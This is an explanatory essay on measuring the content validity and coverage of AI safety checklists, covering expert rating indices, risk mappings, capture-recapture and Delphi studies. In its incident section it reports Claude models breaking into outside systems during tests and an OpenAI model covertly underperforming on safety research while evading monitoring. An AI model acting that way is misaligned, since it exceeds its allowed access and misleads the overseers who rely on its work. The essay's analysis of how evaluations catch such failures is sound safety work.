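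Wilson and colleagues got their closest match from the normal approximation, which replaces the stepwise probabilities of coin-tossing with a smooth bell curve. It matched only if Schipper had used a stricter limit of 2.5% instead of the 5% Lawshe reported. They concluded that Lawshe had probably mislabelled the table, and they published new minimum values, mostly much lower. For ten experts and a 5% limit, the new minimum is 0.52, so the payment item would pass with its value of 0.60.

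Ayre and Scally found two mistakes in this reconstruction. First, Wilson and colleagues misread the output of Excel's CRITBINOM function. For a panel of 15, it returns 11, which means that panelists voting by coin toss would give an item 11 votes or fewer at least 95% of the time. An item therefore needs 12 votes, but Wilson and colleagues set the minimum at 11, and they were one vote short for every other panel size too. Second, they used the bell curve without the usual half-vote adjustment for votes being whole numbers. With that adjustment, Ayre and Scally reproduced Schipper's minimums for panels of ten or more, except for a difference of 0.01 at 13. Using exact probabilities, they also reproduced the minimums for smaller panels, including the rise between eight and nine, which had been correct.

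Ayre and Scally's explanation, the half-vote adjustment, fits Schipper's table better than the stricter limit that Wilson and colleagues proposed. Both give 0.62 at ten experts, but at 40 experts the adjustment gives 0.29, which matches the table, while the stricter limit gives 0.31. Software can now calculate the exact probabilities, so nobody needs the approximation. *A review of Lawshe's method for calculating content validity* (2023) also supports using the exact calculation instead.

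For the payment item, though, the dispute is only over whether 5.5% is close enough to 5%. The assumptions behind the test can matter more. Lawshe's experts chose among three answers, and if people with no opinion picked each answer equally often, only a third of them would vote "essential", so seven votes out of ten would be enough. The 2023 review describes another alternative, a Bayesian test that starts by treating every approval rate as equally likely and then updates on the votes. After eight votes out of ten, the probability that the true rate is half or less is 3.3%, so the payment item passes that test.

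### Counting "relevant" ratings

Nurse researchers typically use a different figure, the content validity index. Each expert rates an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counts as favourable. The item-level index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who rate the item favourably. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, suggested treating an I-CVI of 0.78 or more as evidence of good content validity when at least three experts have rated the item. The payment item's I-CVI of 0.80 meets that threshold.

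Polit, Beck and Owen preferred this index to statistics that measure agreement as such. If ten experts all find an item irrelevant, they agree perfectly, but the item should still go. They also saw a weakness in the index, which makes no allowance for agreement by chance, and they proposed a modified kappa (k*) to correct it:

Pc = N! / (A! × (N − A)!) × 0.5^N

k* = (I-CVI − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

Pc is the probability that exactly A of N experts would rate an item favourably if each were equally likely to approve or reject it at random. When eight out of ten approve, Pc is 45/1,024, or 0.044, and k* is (0.80 − 0.044)/(1 − 0.044), or about 0.79. Halek, Holle and Bartholomeyczik (2017) evaluated an assessment for nursing-home residents with dementia in *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*. They report the same values for items that eight of their ten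 experts approved, and they class a k* above 0.74 as excellent.

An item with eight votes can fail Lawshe's test and still rate as excellent on modified kappa, although both calculations model chance as experts voting by coin toss. Lawshe's test rejects an item unless its result would be rare under such voting. Modified kappa only adjusts the item's score for the probability of getting exactly that result by chance, so the score hardly changes when that probability is small.

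This makes k* a weak correction for chance. If five of ten experts approve an item, which is the average result of voting by coin toss, a full correction would give zero, but k* is 0.34. If every expert approves, k* is 1 whatever the size of the panel. Three experts voting by coin toss would all approve an item one time in eight, and its k* would still be 1. Lawshe's table avoids this problem by starting at five experts, who would all vote "essential" by chance only about 3% of the time.

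Experts also judge different things under the two methods: whether an item is relevant in one, and whether it is essential in the other. A control can be relevant to safety without being essential, so an item can pass one test and fail the other without the results contradicting each other. The invented example gives the payment item eight votes under both methods to keep the arithmetic comparable. In practice, fewer experts would probably call it essential than relevant, so the results would be further apart.

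Asking whether an item is "essential" seems better for a pass-or-fail certificate, because a vendor who fails the item may lose a sale. But the question can mislead when one safeguard can replace another. Suppose a second item requires the bank's own software to block large payments from the agent. Experts might reasonably call neither item essential, since either control would be enough. Lawshe's method would then remove both, and an agent with no limit on its payments could pass the checklist.

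### One figure for the whole checklist

Readers rarely see the ratings of individual items. They are more likely to see a scale-level index (S-CVI), which summarises the whole instrument. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were calculating the S-CVI in two ways, and that readers couldn't always tell which one a study had used.

S-CVI/Ave is the average of the item-level indices. S-CVI/UA, for universal agreement, is the share of items that every expert rated as relevant. If nine out of ten experts rate each item as relevant, the average is 0.90 but universal agreement can be zero. Real differences are less extreme but still large. When experts rated the relevance of Halek and colleagues' 18 questions about residents' behaviour, the average was 0.92 but universal agreement was only 0.56, which is below the usual minimum of 0.80.

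Universal agreement falls sharply as the panel grows. If each expert independently approves an item with probability 0.9, all the experts will approve it 73% of the time on a panel of three (0.9³), but only 35% of the time on a panel of ten (0.9¹⁰). The item is equally good in both cases, so authors can raise the figure by using a smaller panel.

The average doesn't have this fault, but it can hide a bad item. A checklist with 19 items that every expert approves and one that nobody approves has an S-CVI/Ave of 0.95. Halek and colleagues followed Polit and Beck's advice and published both figures. They also published the votes on each item, which are more useful than either figure.

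Lawshe also proposed a summary figure, also called the content validity index, which averages the CVRs of only the accepted items. The 2023 review argues for including the rejected ones. Researchers still have considerable freedom in choosing the minimum acceptable average, as the review's own study of a Chilean instrument for assessing trainee teachers shows. Of its 71 items, 56 had a CVR above 0.71, and the average over all 71 was 0.77. Earlier writers had suggested minimums of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for that average. The researchers chose 0.7 "for the convenience of maintaining all the items", and kept all 71.

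### How a questionnaire about AI reached 0.99

TAIGHA, a questionnaire about trust in health advice from AI, has one of the highest content validity scores a reader is likely to see. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, asked ten experts to rate 28 draft items for relevance and for how well they represented trust or distrust. They dropped the eight items that scored below 0.80. Universal agreement was still too low, so they also dropped the ten items that scored exactly 0.80. The abstract reports an S-CVI/Ave of 0.99 for the remaining ten.

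| Items included | Number of items | S-CVI/Ave | S-CVI/UA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the items that the experts rated | 28 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Items scoring 0.80 or more | 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Items scoring above 0.80 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The first row can be calculated from the votes that Kopka and colleagues published. No expert changed a rating between the first row and the last, so the average rose only because low-rated items were removed. After the second cut, every remaining item had at least nine favourable ratings out of ten, so the average could not have been lower than 0.90. To get an average for the ten remaining items that was not inflated by this selection, Kopka and colleagues would have needed a new panel to rate them.

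Dropping poorly rated items is normal, and Kopka and colleagues described every step. They also had 30 members of the public rate the items' clarity and 385 people complete the questionnaire after receiving AI advice about a medical scenario. Scores on the trust items correlated modestly (0.37) with whether people followed the advice, which is evidence about behaviour that the experts' ratings could not provide.

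The TAIGHA questionnaire measures users' trust in a system, not the system's trustworthiness, as Kopka and colleagues note. One item reads "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." A patient could strongly agree while following advice that would put them in hospital. A high score would therefore not show that a company's product is safe, and if the product were unsafe, high trust would increase the harm.

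### Experts who don't toss coins

Correcting for chance agreement only addresses experts who rate items at random. A more plausible problem is that the checklist's developers will invite colleagues who share their outlook or don't want to disappoint them.

Suppose each of ten sympathetic experts has a 90% chance of approving any item, good or bad. A worthless item then has a 93% chance of getting the eight votes it needs for an acceptable I-CVI, and a 74% chance of getting the nine it needs under Lawshe's stricter rule. Both methods would correctly show that the experts were not approving items at random. But a reader who saw only the final score could not tell this panel from one that had thought hard about every item.

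The TAIGHA panel could have had this problem, since Kopka and colleagues recruited it through their own professional network and only four of the ten experts had done research on trust. But 18 of the 28 items received at least two unfavourable ratings, so the experts were clearly willing to object. The headline figure excludes the votes on the rejected items, which are the best evidence of that willingness.

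Lawshe's test also assumes that the experts judge independently. Ten experts who trained in the same laboratory and read the same papers may all favor an item for the same reason, which would make their votes weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Large panels have a different problem, because an item can pass Lawshe's test despite considerable disagreement. With 40 experts, an item passes if 26 rate it essential, even though the other 14 do not. Passing supports the conclusion that more than half of such experts would rate the item essential, which is a low standard for a checklist item that a bank will rely on. A buyer would learn more from the 14 experts' reasons, especially if some of them investigate payment fraud professionally.

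*Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests* (Beck, 2020) reviewed 72 reports of test development, 56 of which involved experts. The choice of experts often seemed arbitrary, and none of the reports adequately described the criteria that determined what the experts contributed. The sample came from German research programmes and two American journals, so it can't show how common these faults are elsewhere. Beck's argument against averaging experts' judgements applies more widely. When experts contradict one another, there is almost never a criterion for deciding who is right, and an average only conceals the disagreement. Beck also warns against asking experts to speculate, for example about whether other people will understand an item.

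### A cheap screen for bad items

Researchers who use these indices can fairly answer that they are a first check and not a proof of validity. The method needs only a short form and some division, and it catches real mistakes. Kopka and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, write 60 candidate items for TAIGHA. Software reduced these to 28 that looked good statistically, and the experts then rejected some of them as irrelevant or inconsistent with the theory. (Using language models as the raters is a separate idea with its own problems.)

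Separate ratings for relevance and clarity can also show how an item needs fixing. Halek and colleagues asked their experts for both. The questions about residents' moods and emotions averaged 0.87 for relevance but only 0.64 for clarity. This suggests that the researchers should reword the questions, whereas a single overall score might have led them to delete useful ones.

This defence works best for low scores. If even friendly experts reject an item, its writers have good reason to reconsider it, while a high score may only reflect a friendly panel. Collecting ratings before publishing an AI checklist makes sense, but the resulting figure would be poor evidence for a claim on the certificate that the checklist is valid.

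Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, argued that how closely a hiring test's content matches the content of the job has little if any bearing on how well the test predicts performance. A reply, *“Content” Still Belongs With “Validity”*, accepted the point as important but maintained that content matters for construct validity and that content relevance is essential to the testing strategy in some situations. Murphy's conclusion is easiest to understand where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so that one test can substitute for another. An AI system that does well on some checklist items need not do well on others, so leaving out the payment item could matter a great deal.

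Experts rate only the items they are given, so finding what is missing takes other methods. Researchers could ask experts directly whether the items represent the whole construct, but they seldom do. Beck counted 113 questions that researchers had put to experts, and only five were about representativeness.

Deleting an item can raise the indices even when it leaves a gap in the checklist. Suppose the payment item belongs to a checklist of ten and every expert approves the other nine. The S-CVI/Ave is 0.98. If the authors delete the payment item, the S-CVI/Ave rises to 1.00, but the bank's agent can then pass without any limit on what it pays out.

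## How can one find out what a checklist leaves out?

To find a missing item, such as a limit on what a bank's AI agent can pay out, a reviewer has to compare the checklist with something outside it. That could be a plan of what the system does, a list of risks compiled by other people, a checklist that another panel made independently, or a record of things that went wrong.

### Drawing a blueprint

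A blueprint is a grid with a row for each part of the construct and a column for each stage of the system's life. The checklist's developers put every item into a cell and look for cells that stay empty.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, classify risks by stage in this way. Eticas, where they work, has audited more than fifty AI systems. Its taxonomy contains 70 kinds of risk, and a tag on each tells auditors whether to look for it in the data, during training and tuning, or once the system is in use. An invented grid for the bank's agent could use the same three stages:

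| Part of "safe for this bank" | Data and design | Training and tuning | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of account details | Items 1 and 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
| Unauthorised payments | Item 5 | Empty | Empty |
| Instructions hidden in emails | Empty | Item 6 | Empty |

Some empty cells in the table are harmless, but the experts who wrote the checklist should have to write down why they left a cell empty. Here they would struggle to explain why nobody checks for unauthorised payments while the agent is in use. A study of the agent's daily work, like the practice analysis behind a nursing exam, can supply the table's rows.

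A filled cell can still mislead if the test in it is too easy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses in the model's input and then tried to make it reveal them. It never did when they simply asked, but it did in 51% of trials when they first showed it one example of a model giving an address away, and in 84% when they showed it three. A checklist with only the first test would have had an item in the right cell and shown no leaks. Eticas therefore lists the ways a risk can arise. It lists four for leakage of sensitive information and has written tests for two. The other two stay in the taxonomy as visible blanks.

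Sorting items into a grid also shows when a checklist is lopsided. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions and applies them to an invented company that runs mobile robots. It assigns each question to governance or to one of seven layers of the robots, such as sensing or control. Governance has 127 questions, leaving 32 for the seven layers combined. This is unsurprising for a standard on managing an organisation, but it matters to a buyer who cares whether the robots can detect people.

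Many developers of AI tests skip the early steps of a blueprint. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the concept had several components, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately.

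The choice of tasks was often loose as well. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. Just over half of the benchmarks (55.2%) at least partly followed the logic of a blueprint, by defining a range of possible tasks and deliberately selecting from it. All these percentages are approximate, because two specialists who read the same paper agreed only moderately, with a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

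A blueprint has only the rows that its authors think of. If none of them has considered that two AI agents might collude, the grid has no row for collusion and therefore no empty cell to show that the topic is missing.

### Mapping the items to another list

Reviewers can look for risks that the checklist's writers didn't think of by comparing the checklist with a list of risks that someone else wrote. They match each item to the risks it addresses, and any risk left without an item is a possible gap.

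The largest exercise of this kind on AI tests is *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the study of 194,955 benchmark questions that Caban cited. *Bench-2-CoP* takes its list of risks from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the AI Act's duties for the most capable models into concrete commitments. The Code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do). Prandi and colleagues examined how many questions in well-known benchmarks tested each one.

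The collection held nearly 200,000 questions, too many for people to read, so a language model classified them. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three models then labelled the same sample. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and it then classified the full collection.

| Entry on the EU lists | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
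|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0% |
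| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are averages over the benchmarks, so the largest one does not dominate. They add up to more than 100% because one question can count towards several entries.

Even a large number of questions doesn't show that a risk has been tested well. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. The classifier counted them because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, but Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. An auditor who saw 100,000 questions under "hallucination" could easily conclude that someone had tested the problem thoroughly.

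The zeros also need caution because the study covered only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics. They also left out the confidential evaluations that developers commission from specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo, which are more likely to test whether a model evades oversight. Caban describes the zeros as true of the entire public benchmark corpus, but six benchmarks are too few to support that claim.

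The classifier also found only 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. If the full collection had almost no questions about evading oversight, the sample of 597 probably had none, so nobody tested whether the classifier would recognise one. Prandi and colleagues reply that the gaps are too large for classification errors to matter much, which seems right about the overall imbalance. If the classifier overlooked a few questions, the true count would be small rather than zero, and these six benchmarks would still give a developer almost no evidence about loss of control.

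One could object that the result was predictable, since general-knowledge exams are not designed to test whether a model would copy itself to another computer. The fault would lie with a developer who offered benchmark scores as evidence that a model met the Code, not with the benchmarks themselves.

Eticas tried the same kind of check on its own taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues had already made a table matching their categories to 18 outside frameworks, but they noticed that it could not reveal a category they lacked, because a missing category has no row. They therefore worked in the opposite direction, looking in the taxonomy for each of the twelve risk areas in the generative-AI profile that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2024. The taxonomy covered seven areas directly and four partially, and it lacked one, intellectual property. Eticas does test for leaks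 of confidential information, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider copyright and patents to be outside what an audit of a system can measure. They chose to report the gap rather than claim a weak match, which is more useful to a client who needs to look elsewhere for a copyright review.

Eticas staff did this mapping themselves, and "partial" can be interpreted loosely, but the choice of reference list matters more. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found nothing in NIST's profile that matched their category for AI agents, so a taxonomy that ignored agents would have done just as well in this check.

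Reviewers could avoid that by choosing a longer reference list, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. But the repository keeps near-duplicates from different sources and mixes harms with their causes, so "dataset bias" and "discriminatory outcomes" are separate entries. Almost any checklist would therefore seem to have hundreds of gaps by comparison, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

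### Estimating what two panels both missed

If two panels list hazards independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many hazards neither panel found. Ecologists developed this method, known as capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, tag and release some, then catch a second batch and count how many have tags.

Here is an invented example. Panel A names 40 hazards for the bank's agent. Panel B works separately and names 30. Twenty hazards are on both lists, so the panels have named 50 different hazards in all (40 + 30 − 20). Panel B found 20 of A's 40 hazards, which is half. If B is just as good at finding the hazards that A missed, then B's 30 hazards are half of the total, and the total is about 60:

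N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

About 10 hazards are on neither list. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives a formula for estimating this number directly. The reviewer multiplies the number of hazards that only A found (20) by the number that only B found (10) and divides by the number that both found (20). Researchers often use a variant by Chapman, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. It estimates the total number of hazards, including those on the lists, which is 59.5 in this example.

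*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the conditions this arithmetic requires. The two sources must be independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Researchers must match entries between the lists correctly. Every case must have the same chance of being found, and the population must not change between the two counts.

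Expert panels are likely to violate the first and third conditions. Suppose the bank's agent has 100 hazards, and 40 of them arise in ways that nobody on either panel has come across. The panels would still write the same two lists, and the estimate would still be 60, because it includes only the hazards that panels like these can find.

Shared experience has a similar effect even when no hazard is completely invisible. Both panels will name the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap between their lists large. The estimate comes out too low because it is calculated by dividing by that overlap. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in disease statistics, where the hospital doctors who code a case often also report it to the other registers.

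Some errors raise the estimate instead. If a reviewer fails to see that A's "prompt injection" is the same hazard as B's "instructions hidden in emails", the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The estimate also rises if the panels divided the work between them.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran the experiment with real panels at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members spent two hours on a structured brainstorm and named 61 risks. Five others, matched for profession, spent six hours on a more detailed method and named 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had a match on the other. With partial matches counted as half, the two lists together held roughly 110 different risks, and the estimated total, including risks that neither group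 named, was 190.

The true total was probably higher. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only the steps under its control. Both largely missed problems in communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier incident investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Comparing a panel's list with another list is therefore a better way to find omissions than asking the panel whether its list is complete.

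Matching the lists also introduced error. Two researchers compared them separately and at first agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48), then settled their differences by discussion.

A third list lets researchers check whether the first two depend on each other. The researchers in Bohol found that two sets of official death records were closely linked, so they merged them into one source and compared it with church records. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk exist, but their authors read one another's work, so agreement between two of them may only mean that one borrowed from the other. Reviewers of AI checklists would do better to merge related lists in the same way and compare the result with a list by people from a different background, such as investigators of payment fraud.

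More elaborate statistical methods can correct for some of the dependence. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, tested five methods on simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases, and each was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, methods that allowed for dependence came within 20–30% of the true number. But Braeye and colleagues knew what dependence to correct for because they had built it into the simulation, and nobody knows this for hazards.

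Software engineers have tested the method against a known answer. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts how Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents and had professionals inspect them. Organisers of a hazard panel could similarly hold back a few documented hazards and count how many the panel finds unaided. They would also need enough people, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors, each counted separately.

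### Testing the list against incidents

Incidents can reveal hazards that no panel thought of. To test a checklist fairly, a reviewer takes a fixed version of it and collects incidents that its authors had not seen. For each incident, the reviewer looks for an item that an honest auditor would have marked as failed using only the evidence available before the incident. An item that merely mentions the topic should not count.

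Surve and colleagues applied their 159 questions from ISO/IEC 42001 to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The public record contained enough evidence to answer 51 of the questions. Cruise failed 50 of them and passed one. The failed questions included ones about the company's incomplete disclosure, the car's perception of the pedestrian, the decision to move again, and the remote staff's inability to intervene in time.

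This result shows that each of these failures fits somewhere in the standard, but not that an audit would have found them. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same public documents to score the questions and to interpret the results, and that those documents were mostly about failures. ISO also published the standard two months after the accident, so no auditor could have used it beforehand. Many of its requirements are also broad. A reviewer who already knows what went wrong can fit almost any operational failure under a question about whether a company controls its operations properly. To find out whether the questions distinguish dangerous operators from careful ones, someone would have to apply them to similar companies that had no accident.

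The EU's lists of capabilities and propensities already existed in 2025, so they can be tested against two later disclosures, both from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone, and that the company's monitoring mostly failed to detect this.

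| What went wrong | Closest entries on the EU lists | What an assessor would still have had to think of |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into outside systems | Offensive cyber capabilities; tendency to use capabilities harmfully | Testing how a model behaves when its instructions wrongly describe real systems as simulated |
| The test environment was online | None | Checking the partner's network |
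| A model quietly did poor safety research | Evading human oversight; misalignment with human intent | Comparing its work on matched tasks, only some of them presented as safety research |

The lists cover the topics raised by both models' behaviour and miss only the network fault, which one would not expect to find on a list of model traits. They do much worse when judged by whether an assessor would have caught the problem. The break-ins happened while Anthropic was testing offensive cyber capabilities, so that entry led to the tests in which things went wrong. "Evading human oversight" fits what OpenAI found, but Prandi and colleagues found no question under that heading in their six benchmarks.

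Older lists would probably have helped less. NIST's 2024 profile has an area for information security but, according to the Eticas mapping, nothing that matches the risks specific to agents. An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 might have asked how Anthropic supervises its suppliers, but could still have accepted a well-documented arrangement with the partner whose network was misconfigured.

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias can lead a defender of the checklist to read a vague item generously and decide that it covered the incident. It can also lead a critic to consider the missing item obvious, although a year earlier it would have been one of hundreds of plausible suggestions.

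*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, so someone could have written checklist items on them in advance. But system cards describe many kinds of behaviour, and people knew which two to look up only after the incidents.

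Reviewers can limit the bias by having people judge the checklist without knowing which incidents really happened. They could mix descriptions of real incidents with equally detailed invented ones and ask the judges which checklist items, if any, would have warned of each one. If the judges find a matching item for every incident, real or invented, the items are probably too vague to be useful.

Disclosed incidents are also a biased sample, because companies can only disclose what they notice. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three incidents. It found the fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A model that hides poor work is harder to detect than one that breaks into someone else's server, so a checklist tested only against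 known incidents will tend to seem better at covering hidden failures than it is.

### Why coverage decays

A checklist can lose coverage even if its text stays the same, because the hazards of an AI system increase whenever it learns to do something new. This breaks capture-recapture's assumption of a fixed population, which the French researchers could take for granted because they were counting people who had died.

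Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the publication dates of the frameworks in their study with the arrival of AI agents. Every framework with binding obligations was finished before or while agents came into wide use. The frameworks that deal with agents directly all date from 2025 or later. Standards bodies and legislators need several years to agree on a text, whereas agents went from novelty to common product in about eighteen months. Assessing an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 alone will therefore give a partial result, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues recommend adding a newer list written for agents, such as AIUC-1.

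Individual items can also become less informative over time. Developers improve their models until the leading ones all score about the same on a benchmark, which then no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports on a study of 60 benchmarks in which this had happened to 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so even newer benchmarks are often affected. An item that every system passes can still belong on a safety checklist, just as inspectors are right to keep a brake test that nearly every new car passes. But developers may have learned to pass the item without making their systems safer, and the experts who wrote the checklist should find out whether this has happened.

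Experts can keep a checklist current only if they revise it often, which includes removing items. Eticas has retired 25 kinds of risk from its taxonomy and classes 38 of the remaining 70 as emerging. A fixed review date is a poor guide to when the next revision is due, because AI systems do not gain new abilities on a schedule. If the bank lets its agent open accounts as well as make payments, the blueprint needs another row that day, even if the certificate has two years left to run.

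## How do the rules of a Delphi study decide which items survive?

A checklist can also lack an item that an expert proposed, because too few of the other panellists voted for it. The organisers of a Delphi study choose the wording of the question, the rating scale and the consensus threshold, which is the share of panellists who must agree before an item stays on the list. In one experiment, changing the scale more than doubled the number of items that passed, even though the same people rated the same items.

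### From counting bombs to choosing requirements

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to get better estimates from experts. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the first study, in which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Delphi became widely known in the 1960s, when Helmer and a colleague used it to forecast technology.

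Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, described the problems with face-to-face discussion that led RAND to develop an alternative. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the interests of the group or its members instead of the problem, and people feel pressure to conform. RAND addressed these problems by keeping responses anonymous, controlling the feedback experts received, and using a statistic such as the median to represent the group's opinion.

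Dalkey tested the effects of discussion and feedback on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups that answered about 350 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. But nobody can look up whether an item belongs on a safety checklist, so these results don't show that panels choose items better after feedback. Dalkey acknowledged that the experiments dealt with facts and that value judgements tend to be vaguer.

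RAND later published a much harsher assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. It recommended replacing the method with more rigorous questionnaires for everything except informal exercises. Delphi spread anyway, especially in medicine, where researchers now often use it to agree on core outcome sets. These are short lists of results, such as pain or survival, that every trial for a condition should report. Most experiments on Delphi rules come from this work.

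### An item's route through the rounds

Suppose a panel is choosing items for the bank's checklist, and one candidate is the limit on the AI agent's payments. The organisers first recruit the experts. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 health studies and found a median of 31 participants in the first round and 26 in the last.

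In a classic Delphi study, the first round is an open question, such as "What should a bank check before it gives an AI agent access to accounts?" The organisers turn the replies into items. Only 22% of the studies in the review began this way. Most organisers drafted a list themselves and asked the panel to rate it, usually with space for comments. A drafted list saves the panel a lot of work, but it lets the organisers decide what the experts consider first. The panel votes on a missing item, such as a payment limit, only if somebody notices the gap and writes it in.

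Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, recommend an open first round so that researchers don't impose their views on the panel. Most of the 15 studies they reviewed had not used one. The concern is reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether giving the panel a list exaggerates the importance of the outcomes that researchers favour.

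Letting participants suggest items may do little to fix gaps in the starting list. In *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021) gave participants a list of 53 possible outcomes for trials on pelvic girdle pain, a common problem in pregnancy, and let them propose more. Patients made 16 suggestions. The organisers accepted four as new outcomes, and none of the four reached the final set. Those four may have been less important than the outcomes already listed, but the result can't show what patients would have named without a list.

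Next, the panellists rate each item, most often on a five-point scale. The organisers report the group's ratings back to them, sometimes with a summary of the comments, and everyone rates the items again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes Helmer's version, in which panellists whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the answers had to defend or reconsider them. A fraud investigator who gave the payment limit an unusually high rating would have had to explain why, and the others could have learned from the answer. Today's feedback is mainly statistics, which would show only that someone had given a high rating.

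The rule for ending the rounds also affects which items survive. Of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review, 30% stopped after a number of rounds fixed in advance and 23% when they had reached consensus. Only 9% stopped because the ratings had become stable, and for 46% the reason was unclear. When the number of rounds is fixed, the payment limit can fail even though support for it is still growing.

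Even then, the people running the study may overrule the panel, as COSMIN's steering committee did on item banks. *Developing a socio-ecological framework for promoting physical activity among Chinese children* describes keeping items that narrowly failed a statistical criterion if comments strongly supported them and the research team considered them theoretically essential. The team may have been right about those items, but it kept them on its own judgement.

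A final meeting can also remove items that the panel approved. Remus and colleagues' Delphi study produced 25 outcomes, which 11 people then cut to five at a meeting. They considered sexual functioning important but dropped it as a separate outcome because "function" already covered it. That works if everyone who uses the list knows what "function" includes. If a committee similarly merged the payment limit into "appropriate human oversight", an auditor who had not attended the meeting might never check for a limit.

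### Nineteen goals on three scales

Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, isolated the effect of the rating scale by having the same people use three different scales. Eighty-seven patients awaiting knee replacements at five German hospitals rated 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or a greater walking distance, and rated them again two days to two weeks later.

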